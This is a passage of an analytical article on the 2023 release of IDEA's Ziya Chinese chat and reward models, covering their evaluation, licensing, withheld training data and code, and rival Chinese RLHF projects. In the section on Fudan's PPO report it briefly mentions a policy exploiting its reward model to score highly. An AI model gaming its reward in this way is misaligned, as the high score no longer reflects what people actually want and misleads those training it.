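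Only this second comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because CCNL also replaced the base model and the fine-tuning data between v1.1 and Ziya2-13B-Chat. The new base model alone could account for much of the 66.5%. In Gan and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 2 without any of CCNL's training beat the first Ziya base model on all six benchmarks. On CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, it scored 37.9% against 31.1%.

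A win rate of 58.4% is a modest gain, and its reliability depends on the number of prompts, which Fengshenbang doesn't report. IDEA-CCNL tested a related writing model on 170 prompts (100 according to the English version of its model card) and treated anything above 55% as a significant win. With one judgment per prompt, the 95% margin of error on the 58.4% would be about 6 percentage points for 170 prompts and about 7 for 100. For 50 prompts it would be about 10, enough to include an even result. RLHF probably improved the model, but the size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

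Fengshenbang also doesn't report how many raters took part, whether they knew which model had written each answer, or how often they agreed. Results by task would be especially useful, because CCNL aimed its RLHF at question answering, writing and safety, but the raters also judged maths and language understanding. The 58.4% could come from a small improvement on every task, or from much better writing and slightly worse maths.

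## How early and how open the release was

IDEA announced Ziya as an open-source series in May 2023, according to the headline in the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. IDEA released the finished models but very little else, so outsiders could run the chat model and score answers with the reward model, but they couldn't repeat the training behind either.

### What outsiders could get

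| Part | What IDEA released | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat models v1 and v1.1 | Delta weights | LLaMA's licence, non-commercial |
| 13B base model | Delta weights | LLaMA's licence, non-commercial |
| Reward model | Complete weights | Tagged "gpl" |
| 7B model beneath the reward model | No known release | – |
| Preference rankings | No known release | – |
| Code for reward-model training and PPO | No known release | – |
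| Paper on the feedback training | No known release | – |

Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use, and IDEA-CCNL says the licence also kept it from publishing the chat model's complete weights. It instead published delta weights, which are Ziya's parameters minus LLaMA's. To reconstruct the complete model, users have to obtain the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, convert it to Hugging Face's format, and run a script that adds the delta weights to LLaMA's.

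IDEA-CCNL adapted the script from FastChat, an open-source toolkit for chat models, and doesn't explain what it changed. Ziya's larger vocabulary is a likely reason for the adaptation, because LLaMA has no matching parameters to subtract for the 7,410 added tokens. IDEA-CCNL released the base model in the same way and cites the same licence for version 1.1.

The switch to delta weights came on 30 May. Qianguo closed the first request for it without merging, then filed another that added instructions for users, which a colleague merged. If the earlier files were complete, the full weights were available for up to 13 days. Anyone who kept a copy could subtract the delta weights from it to recover LLaMA, apart from rounding errors, so the switch protected Meta's model only from people who had not already downloaded those files.

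The chat model's licence terms also conflict. Its Hugging Face tag is GPL-3.0, which allows commercial use, but IDEA-CCNL forbids commercial use in the model card. A company would have to follow the card, since IDEA couldn't grant rights to LLaMA that Meta had withheld.

The reward model raises the same licensing problem, but IDEA handled it differently. IDEA-CCNL uploaded the complete weights in seven files under a plain "gpl" tag, and the model card doesn't mention LLaMA's licence. Meta's restrictions probably cover this model too, since it is exactly the size of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with a scoring layer. Researchers could download and use it without asking Meta, but the legal position for businesses was unclear.

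The README's list of Ziya models includes the 13-billion-parameter base model but no smaller base model. If CCNL gave the 7-billion-parameter model any extra training before training it as a reward model, outside researchers cannot separate the effect of that extra training from the effect of the preference data. In that case, they also cannot train a second reward model from the same starting point on different rankings.

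The missing rankings are the bigger loss. On 13 June 2023, Hugging Face user ycchen asked whether IDEA would publish Ziya's training data (*请问是否会公开Ziya的训练数据?*, 2023). The question still had no reply in 2025. Even the 3,600 rankings from public datasets can't be obtained in practice, because IDEA-CCNL doesn't identify which items it kept after filtering.

IDEA-CCNL describes the training framework as internal. The README links to examples for fine-tuning Ziya and for running it in less memory, but to none for training a reward model or running PPO. The last recorded change to the repository was in August 2024, 15 months after the release, so the missing code doesn't seem to have been added later.

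No paper supplies the missing details. IDEA-CCNL asks users of the chat model to cite *Fengshenbang 1.0*, which came out in 2022, before Ziya existed. The paper linked from the chat model's tags describes UniMC, an earlier IDEA model for classifying text without task-specific examples.

### Other Chinese releases of 2023

Ziya had many competitors. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome Pretrained Chinese NLP Models*, a community list, has 16 entries for general chat models from March and April 2023 alone. The table compares Ziya with the projects closest to it and covers only the parts each project released at about the date given. A dash means that the part isn't known to have been included.

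| Project | Date (2023) | Chat model | RLHF code | Preference data | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGLM-6B (Tsinghua) | March | Yes | – | – | – |
| BELLE (Beike) | March | Yes | – | – | – |
| PanGu models by the developer sunzeyeah | 23 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes, date unknown | Scored answers | Yes, 350M parameters |
| ColossalChat (HPC-AI Tech) | 29 March | Announced | Yes | – | – |
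| MOSS (Fudan) | 20 to 25 April | Yes, before preference training | – | – | Promised |
| PanGu 2.6B pipeline (OpenI) | About May or earlier | – | Yes | – | – |
| Ziya (IDEA) | May | Yes | – | – | Yes, 6.6B parameters |
| Beaver (Peking University) | Before 10 July | Promised | Yes | 10,000 items | Promised |
| MOSS-RLHF (Fudan) | 12 to 13 July | Yes, English | Yes | – | Yes, Chinese and English |

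The ChatGLM-6B and BELLE dates come from the community list and are accurate only to the month. Most of the other dates come from the projects' own upload records or announcements.

"First open Chinese RLHF project" could mean several things, and the answer changes with the meaning.

Ziya wasn't the first Chinese-language chat model reported to use RLHF. Synced's *ColossalChat* (2023) presented a Chinese-English chat model on 29 March, seven weeks before Ziya. It was based on LLaMA, like Ziya, and went through supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO. According to Synced, the existing open alternatives had stopped after the supervised stage.

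Whether ColossalChat counts as Chinese is debatable, though. Its maker describes itself as a Singapore startup (HPC-AI Tech, 2024), and its founder is a professor at the National University of Singapore. ChatGLM-6B is unquestionably Chinese and also predates Ziya. People usually describe it as RLHF-trained, and if they are right, Ziya was not the first even if ColossalChat is excluded.

The hurry is understandable. In slides from July, Tsinghua KEG (2023), the university group that presented the ChatGLM work, concluded from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that its research was still a generation behind. The slides also show RLHF as a step between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

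IDEA kept Ziya's training code internal. The earliest firm date for open training code is 13 March, when HPC-AI Tech announced its software in *Colossal-AI Releases Open Source Framework for ChatGPT Replication* (2023). An undated introduction from the company, *Replicate ChatGPT Training Quickly and Affordable with Open Source Colossal-AI*, includes sample code with a reward model and a PPO trainer. HPC-AI Tech said that a model with 120 million parameters could be trained this way with 1.62 gigabytes of graphics memory. A model that size is far too small to be a useful chatbot, but a student could use it to watch the method work on an ordinary PC.

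ColossalChat extended the code to LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also added a next-token prediction loss to the PPO objective to keep the policy from forgetting earlier learning during reward optimization.

A smaller project on OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, applied the same three stages to PanGu, a Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its developers adapted public code for OpenAI's summarization work and said users needed at least one V100, an older Nvidia processor. In May 2024 the platform dated the files only as "1 year ago", so the pipeline may be older than Ziya or about the same age. Users had to collect the human feedback themselves.

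These releases and Ziya's were nearly complementary. ColossalChat provided code for RLHF but no trained reward model. Ziya's release included a reward model, but not the training code. By June 2023, a capable team could in principle have combined the two to train its own Chinese chat model, if it was willing to rely on the preferences of IDEA's annotators, which it could not inspect.

IDEA published no preference data. A strong candidate for the first open Chinese preference dataset is *chinese_chatgpt_corpus*, which the individual developer sunzeyeah last updated on 23 March, according to Hugging Face. It has nearly 5.5 million training prompts, each with a list of answers and a whole-number score for each answer. The sources include encyclopaedia text and a question-and-answer site. A developer can turn the scores into preference pairs by treating the higher-scored answer as preferred.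 But it's hard to believe that people compared answers to 5.5 million prompts for this purpose, so whether the corpus counts as human preference data depends on where the scores came from.

ColossalChat's dataset of 104,000 examples is a weaker candidate because it consists of questions and answers without rankings, although Synced describes it as suitable for RLHF. The team collected seed questions from social media, used a language model to generate more, and reported an annotation cost of about $900.

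Unlike Ziya, Peking University's Beaver project released some of its data. The trade site EEPW reported that the team had opened the first 10,000 items of a planned million, with safety labels covering more than ten kinds of harm, including insults, crime and privacy. The team had not yet released the reward model or the cost model, which scores harm. The article is undated, but it must predate the cost model, which was first uploaded on 10 July, according to PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v1.0-cost* (2023). That model is tagged as English, so although Beaver was a Chinese project, it was not meant for judging Chinese text.

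Ziya's best claim to being first is its downloadable Chinese reward model, but the developer sunzeyeah had uploaded one based on PanGu by 6 April, at least a month earlier. One person built that model, which has 350 million parameters, about a nineteenth as many as Ziya's. Ziya's was first only if models that small are excluded.

Fudan University could have been first. It uploaded the supervised version of its MOSS chat model between 20 and 25 April, according to the commit history of OpenMOSS's *moss-moon-003-sft* (2023). Fudan also planned to release a preference model trained on rankings of that model's answers, but in July 2026 the card of *moss-moon-003-sft* still listed it as coming in "the near future".

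A different Fudan project, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), did release a Chinese reward model on 12 July and an English one the next day. Ziya's weights were very probably in place by 25 May, about seven weeks earlier. Ziya's may therefore have been the first downloadable reward model for Chinese with billions of parameters, and the first that a Chinese institution released alongside an RLHF-trained chat model, though an obscure earlier upload could disprove either claim. The community list has no other reward model in its tables of general base and chat models, but it also omits Fudan's and sunzeyeah's, so it is weak evidence that no earlier one exists.

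### A better-documented release seven weeks later

Fudan's release is the most useful comparison because it came soon after Ziya's and included much more. Fudan released PPO code and a technical report, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), along with its reward models. The Chinese reward model, *moss-rlhf-reward-model-7B-zh*, was also packaged with licensing in mind. Ablustrund put the weights in a folder called "diff", under a licence that requires people to share the source of modified versions.

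The report by Zheng and colleagues explains choices that IDEA did not discuss. They train the reward model with the usual pairwise loss, but also train it to predict the preferred answer token by token. This preserves its language modeling ability while it learns to score answers. It is unknown whether CCNL did anything similar.

Zheng and colleagues also worked out why PPO runs fail so often. They found that limiting how far the policy can move matters most for stable training, and built a variant called PPO-max based on this. They recommend monitoring answer length, divergence from the starting model, and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model), which were better signs of trouble than the reward itself. That makes sense, because a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model will get a high reward.

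The Fudan team tested the method on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the second being Ziya's size, and concluded that the quality of the reward model limits how good the policy can become. If so, IDEA withheld the information other teams most needed when it published a reward model without its accuracy or data. A team that wanted to learn how to do RLHF in Chinese would have learned much more from Fudan's work in July than from IDEA's in May, though IDEA had already released a usable model for scoring Chinese answers.

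### Who used Ziya, and whether IDEA still maintains it

The chat model was used more than the reward model. At one point Hugging Face counted 1,645 downloads of Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1 in a month, compared with 186 for the reward model, and 32 hosted demos ran on the chat model. Downloads are a poor measure of research use, since one automated test can account for dozens of them.

Some users evidently found the delta weights inconvenient. One, YeungNLP, uploaded a copy of IDEA-CCNL's base model. Another merged version 1.1 with LLaMA, posted the full weights and asked people to make sure they had permission to use LLaMA. Such copies defeated the purpose of the delta format, which relied on everyone getting the original LLaMA weights from Meta.

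The clearest documented use of the reward model is its evaluation in RewardBench, which was possible only because IDEA had publicly released the complete weights. Most of what people outside IDEA know about the model's faults, they know because of that release.

IDEA no longer seems to maintain the series. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 104 open issues for the repository and no push since 13 August 2024. In June 2024, the newest open question in IDEA-CCNL's *Issues* was two months old and concerned an image generator. The README was out of date well before then. Its news section ends in June 2023, and its list of Ziya models omits Ziya2. IDEA-CCNL had promised to keep training the reward model, and CCNL did build a larger one for Ziya2, but the README doesn't list that model either.

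### Chinese reward models since

Later Chinese projects focused on two things that Ziya's release lacked, open data and a way to measure accuracy in Chinese. CheemsBench, from 2025, is a large benchmark for Chinese reward models. Its prompts come from open datasets and human-written instructions, and its answers come from models including Llama, GPT, Qwen and GLM. One of the tasks is translation into classical Chinese, which an English benchmark can't cover. Its developers also released the code and a training set, CheemsPreference.

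*COIG-P*, which appeared in a 2026 conference volume, is a dataset of one million Chinese preference pairs, about 23 times the number of rankings used for Ziya's reward model. It covers 92,000 prompts on chat, coding, maths and other subjects. The developers used 15 language models, nine of them open, instead of having human annotators choose between the answers, because human annotation is expensive and inconsistent and relying on a single model as judge would build that model's biases into the data.

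The developers then trained several Qwen and Infinity-Instruct models on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chat model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or PPO. Scores on AlignBench, a test for Chinese chat models, rose by 2% to 12%. The gain is encouraging but not quite independent evidence of what people prefer, since AlignBench also uses a language model as the judge, and different models' ratings may differ from people's in similar ways.

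DPO also makes preference data more worth releasing than a reward model. A reward model is tied to its base model and becomes outdated with it, but a team can use the same preference pairs to train any newer model, with or without reinforcement learning. IDEA's 40,190 in-house rankings might still be useful today if it had published them.

*COIG-P* also introduced an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a separate human-labelled Chinese test, CRBench, to check it. No score for Ziya's reward model on CheemsBench or CRBench appears to have been published. The Ziya model's weights are still free to download, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the tests and find out whether it judges Chinese better than it judged English.
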